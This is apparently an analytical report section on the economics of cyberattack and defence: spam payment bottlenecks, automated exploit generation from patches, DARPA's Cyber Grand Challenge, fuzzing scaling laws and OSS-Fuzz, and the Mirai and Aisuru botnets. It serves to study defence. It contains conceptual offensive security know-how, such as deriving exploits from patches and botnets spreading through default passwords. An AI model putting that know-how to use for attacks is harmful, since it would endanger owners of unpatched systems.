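Far fewer banks were involved. The researchers obtained payment records for 76 purchases, and only 13 banks had received the money. A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the medicines, imitations and software advertised in the spam. One bank in Azerbaijan served the programmes behind more than 60% of the spam. Two banks, in Latvia and Russia, handled all the software sales.

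The 95% figure is an extrapolation because the team could not buy from every site. It assumed that all sites in a sales programme used the same bank, and the test purchases support this, with only two exceptions.

Payment was a bottleneck because a spammer who lost a bank would struggle to find another. The study gives no evidence that the banks were slow or that they limited the number of sales, in the way that a shortage of money mules limits the use of stolen passwords. While the banks cooperated, a cheaper way to send spam could still increase sales.

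Levchenko and colleagues judge a defence by what it costs to carry out and what it costs the spammer, including both the price of a replacement and the revenue lost in the meantime. Storm's sales were an estimated $9,500 a day. If replacing a server took a day and replacing a bank took a month (both times are invented), spammers with those sales would lose $9,500 in the first case and about $285,000 in the second. A cheaper botnet would not recover any of the $285,000, because messages earn nothing without a working payment system.

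UC San Diego, where many of the researchers worked, presented the findings as evidence that public policy in Western countries could be effective against spam. A card payment passes from the buyer's bank to the seller's through a network such as Visa, which can fine or expel banks that break its rules. In 2010 that pressure was evidently too weak to stop the trade. The study compared possible interventions but did not test any, so it shows where spammers had the fewest alternatives but not how quickly they would have adapted.

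## Automating the step from a patch to an exploit, 2008 to 2016

Code Red and Slammer both attacked flaws that Microsoft had already patched. A patch protects the machines that install it, but anyone who studies it can learn what is wrong with unpatched machines. For example, if the new version of a program rejects names longer than 100 characters and the old version accepts them, the old version presumably mishandles longer names.

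Spotting such a change takes some skill, because companies usually distribute programs without the source code. Specialists use software that lists the differences between the two versions. According to *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post by the security company Errata Security, the relevant changes are fairly easy to find because software makers change as little as possible when they fix a flaw.

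Defenders also built exploits from patches by hand, to learn how to block attacks. The discoverers of the flaw that the Blaster worm used in 2003 refused to publish any details. The post's author was then developing a product that blocks network attacks, and could not write a rule against an attack without knowing what it would look like. The product's developers worked out the flaw from the patch, built a test exploit and used it to write the rule. By 2008 many security companies and criminal groups studied patches regularly. Errata Security thought it likely that somebody would have a working exploit for a major new flaw within 24 hours of the patch.

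### Five patches from Microsoft

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes software that automated part of this work. Many patches add a check that rejects dangerous input. The software compared the patched and unpatched versions of a program, found the new checks and calculated an input that would fail one of them. Companies also add checks for reasons unrelated to security, so the researchers then ran the unpatched program on that input to see whether it was an exploit.

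They reported results for five Microsoft programs. The times below add the comparison of the two versions to the fastest successful calculation.

| Program | Time | What the input did |
|---|---|---|
| Web server filter | 28 seconds | revealed files in protected folders |
| Windows graphics engine | 2 minutes | crashed the program; gave control after repeated attempts |
| Reader for PNG images | 2.2 minutes | crashed the program; gave control after repeated attempts |
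| Part of Windows networking | 3.1 minutes | froze the whole machine |
| Routine used by Internet Explorer | 6.3 minutes | crashed the program; gave control after repeated attempts |

For three of the five patches, the researchers knew of no earlier public exploit. But they had chosen the patches themselves, so five successes out of five do not establish a success rate, and none of their three methods of calculation worked on every program. The approach also depends on the patch adding a check that the exploit's input would fail, so it does not work when a company repairs a flaw by making more room for long inputs.

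Brumley and colleagues worried most about how companies distribute patches. An earlier study had found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines using Windows Update to check for a new patch. An attacker who received the patch early could derive an exploit in minutes and, with a worm as fast as Slammer, reach most of the other machines before they could download it.

The paper proposed three remedies. Companies could disguise their changes, distribute patches faster by letting users' machines pass them on, or send out encrypted patches and later release a short key to everyone at the same time. Each has drawbacks. Disguised code may run more slowly, and machines that are switched off will miss the key. Encryption also delays the repair, which is a problem if a few attackers already know about the flaw.

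Bambenek (2008), in *The Patch Window is Gone*, objected that encryption would delay legitimate users while attackers, who can buy Windows like anyone else, would still get the patches quickly. The delay is a drawback, but Bambenek overlooks the scheme's purpose, which is to deny early recipients a head start. A more serious weakness is that the scheme doesn't protect owners who choose to wait before installing a patch. Dale Peterson, another critic of the paper, noted that operators of critical systems may test a patch for a long time before they install it.

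### One step of five

Coverage of the paper tended to be more dramatic than its results. Schneier (2008), in *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches*, passed on a summary's claim that attackers had a reasonable chance of producing "a working exploit within seconds".

Errata Security disagreed in a post that divided the work into five steps: find what changed, find an input that makes the old code fail, get that input to the code from outside, turn the failure into control of the machine, and adapt the result to different versions of the target. The paper had automated the second step, which in Errata's experience rarely took more than a couple of minutes. Getting the input to the code was usually the hardest part, and gaining control could take several days.

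If Errata was right about the times, the automated step was not the bottleneck. If the second step takes ten minutes of a 24-hour job, a tool that does it instantly saves 0.7% of the time.

The two sides also meant different things by "exploit". Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke a stated safety rule, even if it only crashed the program, while Errata Security reserved the word for a finished attack. For a library, a file of routines that other programs use, Brumley's team counted values passed directly to a routine, which leaves open how an attacker would get those values there. This matters because 84% of Microsoft's security updates in 2006 changed libraries.

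Some of the criticism went too far. Freezing a machine or reading its protected files is already an attack, and neither requires control of the program. Peterson wrote that the method worked only for a subset of flaws involving numbers too large or small for the space set aside for them, but it also worked on the web server flaw, which was of a different kind. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that if a patch cut the number of times a customer could copy a song from four to three, the tool would classify a request for four copies as an exploit. The researchers' final test on the unpatched program would normally have ruled that out, although they had to check two of their five results by hand.

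In a blog post that borrowed the paper's title, the security researcher Gunter Ollmann (2008) accepted that the method was possible but doubted that criminals would invest in it, because a reliable tool would take skilled engineers a lot of effort to build and maintain. The same engineers could already write exploits by hand fast enough for their employers. Ollmann also reported that exploits sold for high prices within hours of a patch and for almost nothing a day or two later, so attackers were evidently willing to pay for speed.

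Brumley and colleagues argued that security requires a conservative estimate of attackers' abilities, which here means assuming that attackers can do whatever researchers have shown to be possible. They did not claim that their method worked in all cases, but a defender cannot know in advance which patches it will work on, so the assumption is sound for designing a system to distribute patches. It doesn't help estimate how much extra harm to expect, and on that question the critics had the better argument, since people were already producing exploits within a day. A Microsoft security official made the same point in *Security Updates and Exploits*, writing that criminals were getting faster "with or without this kind of technology".

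### From a crash to a working attack

Three years later, Avgerinos, Cha, Brumley and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University automated more of the steps. In *AEG* (2011), they conceded that the 2008 paper had not demonstrated exploits that open a command prompt with full control of a machine. Their new system searched a program's source code for a flaw without needing a patch, then built an exploit and ran it to check that it opened a command prompt.

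The system produced 16 working exploits for 14 open-source programs. It took just under two minutes per exploit on average, and less than 20 seconds for nine of the 16. Two exploits used previously unreported flaws. Avgerinos and colleagues concluded that untrained attackers would not struggle to find and exploit new flaws. In the terms used earlier, they expected capability uplift for novices as well as throughput uplift for experts.

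That conclusion was too strong for the evidence. The researchers picked the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, and for six of the 16 exploits a person had to give the system a hint about the input's format. Only two of the exploits worked across a network. All 16 relied on one of two well-understood kinds of flaw, either writing past the end of a temporary storage area called the stack or letting a user's text act as formatting instructions. The researchers also set aside common defences such as address randomisation, which moves a program's contents to unpredictable places in memory.

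Automatically generated exploits can help defenders decide which bugs to fix first by showing which ones an attacker could use. *Automatic Exploit Generation* (Avgerinos and colleagues, 2014) notes that the bug database for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, listed more than 103,000 open bugs in January 2013.

Running such a system on thousands of programs was cheap. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a study of 37,391 Linux programs with a later system called Mayhem. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and turned 250 of them into exploits that opened a command prompt, at $21 per exploit. Brumley compared this with a human hacker who had earned $145,000 for three working exploits, or about $48,000 each. The comparison overstates Mayhem's advantage, because the hacker's figure is a payment rather than a production cost, and an exploit's value depends on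 its target. Mayhem is still a useful example of how the expected cost per success can be low even when the success rate is low, since fewer than 2% of the thousands of bugs it found led to an exploit.

Sean Heelan, who had built a similar system for a master's thesis in 2009, came to think that the approach would not extend to harder targets. In a summary of a later doctoral thesis, *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, Heelan traced the problem to the systems' assumption that an input that crashed a program could be converted into an exploit in one go. A human expert usually treats the crash as a starting point and discards most of the original input. The finished exploit may be a fairly complex program with several stages, each solving a different problem.

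Heelan reviewed the field in 2016 and found that almost every system still targeted stack flaws. None dealt with address randomisation, and none attacked web browsers or operating system kernels. Heelan proposed instead automating the stages separately and having a person handle those that no machine could yet solve. Such a tool would mainly help people who already know how to write exploits produce them faster, and its value would depend on whether it automated the slow stages.

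### A contest between machines

Heelan's criticism covered every entrant in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA wanted to speed up the development of machines that find and patch flaws before attackers can use them (DARPA, 2016). More than 100 teams entered. In the qualifying round of June 2015, their machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, each with at least one deliberate flaw, and any human help disqualified a team, according to Trail of Bits's *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015).

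Seven machines reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, which lasted 96 rounds and just over nine hours. Each machine defended its own copies of a set of programs and attacked its rivals' copies. According to fuzyll, in *the only winning move*, the score for each program was:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

The availability score measured whether the program still did its job, the security score measured whether it withstood attacks, and the evaluation score measured whether the machine had proved flaws in its rivals' copies. The organisers multiplied the three scores, so a bad patch could lower the total more than an unrepaired flaw. If a patch doubled the security score but cut availability from 1 to 0.4 (invented figures), the total would fall by a fifth. The machines therefore had to decide whether each patch was worth installing.

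Mayhem won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points, although it had trouble keeping its programs available in the middle of the game. The runner-up scored 262,036, and less than 11% separated first place from last, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The machines produced a total of 421 pieces of security software. One machine demonstrated a version of a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that researchers had long used as an example of what automatic analysis could not find.

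Most of the successes were easier. Chris Eagle wrote on a security mailing list in 2017 that the machines had proved flaws in 20 of the programs, and that at least five of those programs contained flaws the designers had not intended. Most of the proven flaws were stack overflows, and Eagle counted only one genuine success against the heap, the memory a program allocates as it runs. This fits Heelan's account of what the systems could do.

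Teams in the contest could also learn from their rivals' patches, and one team used this to mislead them by planting an obvious flaw in most of its patched programs. The flaw was easy to reach on a copy that a rival ran for analysis, but unreachable on the contest's own machines. Some rivals abandoned working attacks to pursue the decoy, according to *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event* (2018).

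Mayhem then played against human teams at DEF CON, a hacking conference, and came last of 15. Mike Walker, who ran the programme for DARPA, had predicted this, but he called the contest a proof of principle for defence at machine speed and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight.

The comparison applies better to writing patches than to installing them. A machine in the contest could install its own patch without approval, on programs and an operating system built for the contest. Elsewhere, millions of owners each decide when to install a patch, and the contest did not test ways to speed that up. A later DARPA contest, held from 2023 to 2025, used real software and systems that use large language models, according to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), but it also focused on finding and patching flaws.

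### How much a faster exploit can add

Once a patch exists, an exploit for that flaw works only on machines that have not installed it. The number of additional machines that a faster exploit puts at risk is therefore easy to define:

extra machines exposed = machines that install the patch after the faster exploit appears but before the slower one would have

The table applies this to two sets of machines. In one, 80% install the patch within a day, which is how quickly machines checked Windows Update in the study from before 2008. In the other, half install it within 152 days, as with an Adobe Reader patch in 2011. Both columns assume that a constant fraction of the remaining machines installs the patch each day.

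| Exploit ready after | Still unpatched, fast updates | Still unpatched, slow updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 day | 20% | 99.5% |
| 11 days | almost none | 95% |

Exploit speed matters most where owners patch quickly. With fast updates, an attacker who needs five minutes instead of a day finds five times as many machines open to attack. The same gain in speed makes almost no difference when updates are slow, because nearly all the machines are open either way. Brumley and colleagues had fast patching in mind, while Peterson's critical systems are patched slowly.

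Measurements from the following years suggest that patching was slow. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) studied 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular Windows programs, using data from 8.4 million machines. The first known exploit could be dated for 54 of the vulnerabilities. In the median case, at most 14% of the vulnerable machines had been patched by then. If the exploit had appeared at the same time as the patch, 100% of the machines would have been unpatched instead of at least 86%, an increase of at most about a sixth. A faster exploit would also have given attackers longer to work on the machines that stayed unpatched. Dumitraș, who co-wrote the study, cautioned in *Impact of Shared Code on Vulnerability Patching* (2015) that these figures measure opportunities for attack and not successful attacks, since a machine may have other protection.

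Attackers and defenders had both been getting faster for some time. *MS08-067*, a presentation by Mador, Childs and Misner on Microsoft's response to serious flaws, compared four worms. Microsoft learned of the first exploit 11 days after the patch for Blaster in 2003, four days after for Sasser in 2004 and two days after for Zotob in 2005. The number of systems that installed the patch in its first week rose from 36 million to 95 million and then 127 million. These worms had caused serious trouble, so the comparison is weak evidence about the average flaw.

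The fourth worm, Conficker, shows that the speed of an exploit and the damage it does can be only loosely connected. Microsoft patched the flaw that Conficker used in October 2008, but attackers were already exploiting it 11 days earlier. Within a week of the patch's release, 409 million systems had installed it. The version of Conficker that spread widely appeared more than two months after the patch. There were still unpatched machines for it to attack, although it also spread by guessing weak passwords and through removable drives.

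Defenders can speed up protection without relying on owners to install patches. In August 2008, Microsoft (2008) announced that it would tell security companies about flaws shortly before releasing the patches, so that their products could block attacks on unpatched machines. Microsoft (2009) reported that this early information cut the time one of these companies, Sourcefire, needed to analyse a flaw and build a way to detect attacks on it from about eight hours to about two. The six hours saved matter a lot if an exploit appears on the first day, but very little if it appears two months later.

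Automatic updates help with the slowest part. Nappa and colleagues found that programs with them had significantly lower median patching times. But several programs on one machine may contain the same flawed code, and their makers rarely release patches at the same time. For 80 vulnerabilities in code shared by two programs, the second patch came a median of 11 days after the first, and in one case 118 days. Until the second patch comes out, an attacker can study the first to learn how to attack the unpatched program, and even an owner who installs every update immediately can't patch that program.

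## Fuzzing on thousands of machines, 2013 to 2025

Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can write an exploit or a patch for it. Fuzzing finds flaws through repeated trials, so its cost depends directly on the price and speed of computing.

Fuzzing goes back to a stormy night when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was working from home over a phone line. The rain kept adding stray characters to his commands, and he was surprised that they crashed ordinary programs. He set the problem as a project for a graduate class in the autumn of 1988, according to the university.

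In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) sent streams of random characters to 88 standard Unix programs. Between 24.5% and 33.3% crashed or froze, depending on the version of Unix. One of the bugs came from the same programming habit that the Morris worm had exploited. The test was coarse because it detected only crashes and freezes, not wrong answers.

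Software companies largely ignored fuzzing. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) found that the systems it could compare with the first study had become noticeably more reliable but still failed often. About 40% of the bugs from the first study remained in exactly the same form (Trail of Bits, *Fuzzing Like It's 1989*, 2018). Miller and his colleagues could not understand why a company would turn down "a free and easy source of reliability improvements". Large software companies took another 15 to 20 years to make fuzzing standard practice.

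### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Random characters rarely get far into a program. Suppose a program rejects every file that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte code. A byte has 256 possible values, so getting past the check by random guessing takes an average of 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, attempts. At 1,000 attempts a second, that takes about 50 days.

Michal Zalewski of Google released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a much more efficient fuzzer, in 2013 (moyix, 2016, *Fuzzing with AFL is an Art*). AFL records which branches of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches a new branch, AFL keeps it and makes further changes to it. If the program in the example checks the four-byte code one byte at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, so AFL can find the bytes one after another. Finding all four then takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts, or about a second.

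For the four-byte code, this is purely an efficiency gain, because 50 machines could have guessed it blindly in a day. For an eight-byte code, blind guessing at the same speed would take more than 500 million years, while AFL's method would take about two seconds. No realistic budget could have paid for that result before, so the improvement also made some flaws reachable for the first time.

AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a document on AFL's design, describes a test on a real program in which the starting file reached 163 branches. Blind fuzzing raised the total to 265. With a comparable number of attempts, AFL raised it to 2,597, adding about 24 times as many branches. AFL's advantage was much smaller in a second test, which began with a valid file and allowed only simple changes. In that test, AFL added about twice as many branches as blind fuzzing and found the only crash.

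AFL also saves time on each attempt by loading a program once and copying it for each new input. This typically makes fuzzing 1.5 to 2 times as fast on programs that run quickly. On AFL's home page, *American fuzzy lop*, Zalewski, writing as lcamtuf, lists flaws found with the tool, many of them by other users, in Firefox, Internet Explorer, Safari and OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the Internet.

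### A permanent service

Google began fuzzing its own software on spare computing capacity in 2009 or 2010 and soon did so continuously, according to Arya in *The Evolution of Fuzzing in Finding the Unknowns*. In December 2016, it extended this to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, through a service called OSS-Fuzz. A project's developers write a "fuzz target", a short piece of code that passes generated inputs to the part of the program they want to test. Google's machines then run the tests, report the bugs and check the fixes.

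| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 (potential) |
| February 2019 | over 160 | over 11,000 | not stated |
| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 | over 8,900 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | over 50,000 | over 13,000 |

The first two rows count bugs found and come from Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) and Google (2019). The later two count bugs that the service helped find and fix. They come from a copy of Google's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *ClusterFuzz* and from the service's own page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

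In May 2017, the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day, or about 116 million a second. By 2020, Google was fuzzing its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines. The copied documentation gives 100,000 virtual machines for OSS-Fuzz alone, but several virtual machines can share one physical computer, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

OSS-Fuzz kept finding bugs, with an average of about 380 fixed a month up to February 2023 and about 810 a month over the next 27 months. Developers kept adding projects and writing new code, which brought new bugs. Google reported in 2017 that the service often caught a bug within hours of its introduction, before it could reach users.

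The work of writing fuzz targets also limited fuzzing, since machines cannot test code that no target reaches. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) describes using language models to extend tests to more code without anyone writing more targets by hand. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that targets written or improved by AI found 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL.

### The cost of the next bug

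In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how more computing power affects what fuzzers find. They ran two popular fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs. All the runs together would have taken a single processor more than four years. Most runs lasted six hours, and the researchers repeated each one at least four times. They counted crashes and known vulnerabilities and measured how much of each program's code the fuzzers reached.

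Their two main results can be written as:

time to find the same bugs = time on one machine ÷ number of machines

additional bugs ≈ k × log₂(number of machines)

Here *k* is the number of new bugs found each time the number of machines doubles. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. With 512 machines, finding the known flaws in a set of test programs would take less than a minute instead of 5 hours and 40 minutes. But if each doubling adds one new bug, finding ten new bugs requires 1,024 times as many machines.

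The researchers simulated 512 machines by dividing all the times in the records of their runs by 512, as if one fuzzer had worked 512 times as fast. The first result therefore follows from the method, but the second is an empirical finding because it depends on how slowly new bugs turned up as a run went on. Both rest on the assumption that machines share useful inputs instantly and without overhead. In a small trial, 32 copies of a fuzzer that did not share inputs did little better than 32 blind fuzzers, so finding a new bug probably takes more computing than the simulation indicates.

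The reason for the exponential cost is that some bugs are far easier to trigger than others. If *pᵢ* is the chance that one random input triggers bug *i*, the expected number of bugs found after *n* inputs is:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the easiest bug, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. A thousand inputs will probably find the first bug, and each doubling of the number of inputs will probably find roughly one more. The law depends on this kind of spread in how hard bugs are to find. It doesn't hold if all the bugs are equally easy to find, or if only one is left.

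The exponential law was also only approximate. For three of the six programs the researchers ran AFL on, even exponentially more machines did not give a steady increase in useful inputs. On one of them, 64 machines reached no more code than eight did in the same time. In another program, coverage suddenly began to rise faster after a long run.

### An attacker with twice as many machines

Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with a hypothetical example. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines, a hundred times as many, and finds five critical bugs in a month, which it fixes. An attacker with the same fuzzer then tries 5 million machines, twice as many as Google. According to the paper, the attacker has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug in a month, and would need 250 million machines to find five.

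The paper's 15% looks too low. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 bugs per doubling. The attacker is one doubling ahead of Google and should therefore expect to find 0.75 bugs, which gives a roughly even chance of finding at least one. The 15% matches log 2 ÷ log 100 = 0.15, which is the fraction of a hundredfold increase that one doubling represents. That fraction seems not to have been multiplied by the five bugs that a full hundredfold increase would bring. The figure of 250 million machines does fit the law.

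Even with this correction, outspending a careful defender is expensive. If a machine costs $10 a month (an invented price), Google pays $25 million for its five bugs. The attacker pays $50 million for a 50% chance of finding one that Google missed, and $2.5 billion for five.

Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper. If only the attacker benefits, the same budget buys 3.3 more doublings of computing power, which find about 2.5 more bugs. If Google benefits too and spends as much as before, it can find and fix most of those bugs first. A tenfold efficiency gain would therefore bring the attacker far fewer than ten times as many new bugs. In the first section's example, the attacker's successes did grow tenfold while targets were plentiful.

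The attacker gains much more when the defender has done less. In software that nobody has fuzzed, a few machines can find most of the flaws. Faster machines also proportionally shorten an attacker's search for flaws that a defender has found but not yet fixed.

### A different way of searching

The law applies when the same fuzzer gets more computing power. A better fuzzer changes the chances *pᵢ*, as AFL did for the program with the four-byte code. Böhme and Falk quote several practitioners who made this point when they saw the results. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, wrote that better feedback and better ways of changing inputs can reduce the computing power needed "by orders of magnitude".

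A language model that reads code relies even less on random search. It can notice a mistake in the program's logic and construct an input that triggers it, even if random changes would almost never produce that input. OSS-Fuzz had found 17 vulnerabilities in the video software FFmpeg by May 2017. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later found a 16-year-old flaw there that fuzzers had missed, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

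The two methods still find partly different flaws. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google uses on the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Over six months, a system based on a language model found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This kind of comparison tends to underestimate overlap, so Google's researchers also tested which of the flaws reported since 2023 each tool could have found, and estimated an overlap of about 60%. By either estimate, a defender using only one tool would have missed a substantial share of the flaws.

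DARPA's later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, tested systems that combined language models with fuzzing and other established methods. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the finalists' systems had found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 such flaws. The average task cost about $152.

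The cost per task differs from the cost per flaw because a task could yield several findings or none, but it is low enough to run such a system routinely on a widely used program. In the contest, the systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, though a project's developers would still have to review each patch outside a contest.

### Did fuzzing help attackers first?

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues argued from the history of fuzzing that language models will eventually help defenders more than attackers. They wrote that when large-scale fuzzing began, people feared it would let attackers find flaws faster, and it did. But fuzzers such as AFL later became an essential part of defence. The general pattern, in which growing investment on both sides favours attackers first and defenders later, is called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

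The evidence for the first half is thin, and Carlini and colleagues give no figures for it. *Fuzzing*, a 2018 survey by Manès, Han and colleagues, reports that attackers routinely used fuzzing and that this prompted defenders to look for the same flaws first. This supports the claimed order of events, but it doesn't show how many attacks used flaws found by fuzzing. Some of the "attackers" were presumably testers whom companies hired to break into their own systems, since the survey includes this kind of penetration testing.

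Miller's group published its tools and gave software makers bug reports and fixes, so defenders could have used fuzzing from the start. If attackers did gain an early advantage, it was partly because companies neglected a free method for many years.

The evidence for the second half is better. OSS-Fuzz alone has helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities, and according to Arya, developers fixed 90% of the bugs it reported. But fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it, and nobody knows how often that is true.

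### Does finding flaws use them up?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, raised this problem in 2004. Since a published patch helps attackers against unpatched machines, silence would have been safer if nobody else would have found the flaw. In Rescorla's model, disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if:

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, C_private is the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about it, and C_public is the cost of attacks after it becomes public. If C_private is a quarter of C_public, for example, *p* has to be above 80%.

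To estimate *p*, Rescorla looked for signs that people were running out of flaws to find. If a program has few flaws left, discoveries should slow down, and two people are more likely to find the same one. A US government database provided 1,391 usable vulnerabilities. Of those introduced from 1997 to 2000, only the ones from 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries. Four programs studied separately showed no clear decline. Even with assumptions that favoured disclosure, the stock of flaws took roughly three years to halve.

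Rescorla concluded that the data could not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort, but he did not claim to have proved the opposite. The database had many errors, and he had no way to measure how hard people had searched. He also made an exception for automatic discovery of flaws, which he said might well be worthwhile.

Fuzzing changes both sides of the inequality. A flaw that a free fuzzer can find easily is likely to be rediscovered, because an attacker can run the same tool. By 2017, Google knew of at least one flaw that an independent researcher had also found. Groß's estimates of 25% to 60% are for two very different tools, and two copies of the same fuzzer should overlap more. If OSS-Fuzz catches a flaw before any user has the code, C_public is close to zero, so fixing the flaw is clearly worthwhile. For an old flaw in widely used software, C_public can be large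 because patching is slow.

Repeats of Miller's experiment give mixed evidence on whether the stock of bugs is shrinking. When Trail of Bits ran the old tests on Linux in 2018, 2% of the programs crashed or froze, down from 9% in 1995. But these tests used the original random inputs, so programmers could have fixed those failures without making the programs more reliable in general. Wilson (2021) reports in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* that, about thirty years after the class project, Miller and others found failure rates of 12% on Linux, 15% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD. The two tests covered different sets of programs, so the 2% and 12% figures for Linux don't contradict each other.

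Böhme and Falk's law helps explain why so many flaws remain after thousands of repairs. A fuzzer finds the flaws it can reach with little computation and leaves many rare ones. A new method may find some of these easily, as language models have done in programs that Google had fuzzed for years. Finding flaws therefore leaves fewer for an attacker with the same tools, but it protects much less against an attacker with better ones.

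### Who paid for the defence

Google let open-source projects use its machines for OSS-Fuzz for free. From May 2017, it also offered important projects $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for setting up their tests thoroughly. An attacker can hope to recover the cost of fuzzing from victims, but a volunteer who maintains a free program has no such income. The benefit to defenders here depended on a rich company's willingness to pay as well as on the technology.

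Google's money covered less of the repair work. In 2017, Google acknowledged that joining the service and fixing the bugs was often a lot of work for people who maintained projects in their spare time. Kilian and Ingram made the same point in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026), when Google introduced automated patches to reduce the burden.

AI had made it easy to write plausible vulnerability reports, and invalid ones overwhelmed Google's own reviewers as well. In October 2026, the company therefore stopped accepting some reports in the reward programme for its open-source software, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

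## Botnets of household devices on faster connections, 2016 to 2026

The Mirai botnet of 2016 needed no newly discovered flaw. It broke into cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying passwords that manufacturers had set and owners had never changed. Its operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target so much traffic that it can no longer serve its users. By late 2025, botnets of the same kind were launching attacks 50 times as large as Mirai's best-documented one. The size of such a flood has two components:

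attack size = devices × traffic per device

How much traffic a hijacked device can send depends partly on the speed of its owner's Internet connection. Faster broadband is a general improvement, but it also lets a hijacked camera send more junk traffic per second.

### A list of 62 logins

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed Mirai for seven months, mainly by recording all traffic sent to a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million Internet addresses. Mirai's scans carried an accidental signature, which they found in 116.2 billion of the packets they collected. Chance alone would have produced about 86 such packets.

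Those packets came from 55.4 million addresses, but the botnet was always far smaller, because many home connections change address periodically. The researchers therefore counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour. By that measure, Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and soon held between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 in late November 2016 and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

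Mirai's original list of 62 username and password pairs was enough because manufacturers often gave every unit of a model the same login. One correct pair could open every unit that was reachable from the Internet and still had its original settings. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so another infected device could reinfect it.

Mirai initially spread more slowly than earlier worms, doubling about every 76 minutes, compared with a reported 37 minutes for Code Red. Most infected devices appeared to scan at less than 250 bytes a second, while a machine infected with Slammer scanned about 6,000 times as fast. Antonakakis and colleagues warn that their estimate of Mirai's scanning rate is too low, because devices paused scanning to try passwords and carry out attacks.

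Researchers tracked Mirai's attacks by running a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the orders it received. They counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, many of them game servers. Mirai had earlier attacked KrebsOnSecurity, the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, with 623 gigabits of traffic a second in September 2016. Krebs wrote in KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the attack kept the site offline for nearly four days. A month later, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, cut many people off from Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attacker's other targets suggest that the attack was meant to disrupt gaming services and affected Dyn's other customers incidentally.

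### After the code became public

Mirai's author published its source code on 30 September 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues later identified 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure, although some probably had the same operators. The release was capability uplift for people who could not have written such a program. According to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, one of the new operators attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, and later admitted that a competitor had paid $10,000 for the attack.

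Bursztein, who worked on the Mirai study, found that very few variants built from Mirai's code grew big enough to take down major websites. The variants competed for the same devices, and Mirai shut down rival programs on devices it infected.

In November 2016, another variant exploited a flaw in home routers and knocked 900,000 of them offline on Deutsche Telekom's network. The botnet's operator said in court that this was a mistake, since a router that has stopped working can't be used for attacks.

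### From 0.6 to 31.4 terabits a second

Aisuru, a botnet that appeared in 2024, was built on Mirai's published code. Its attacks reached 6.35 terabits (trillion bits) a second in May 2025 and 29.7 in October, according to *Aisuru botnet* (2025), a report by Cloudflare, which sells protection against DDoS attacks.

That October, Aisuru's operators used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could also infect devices on a home's internal network that outsiders normally cannot reach. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes the method as new and estimates that Kimwolf had at least two million devices by January 2026, many of them unofficial Android TV boxes. Greater efficiency could only partly explain this growth, because faster scanning of the public Internet would not have found devices on internal networks.

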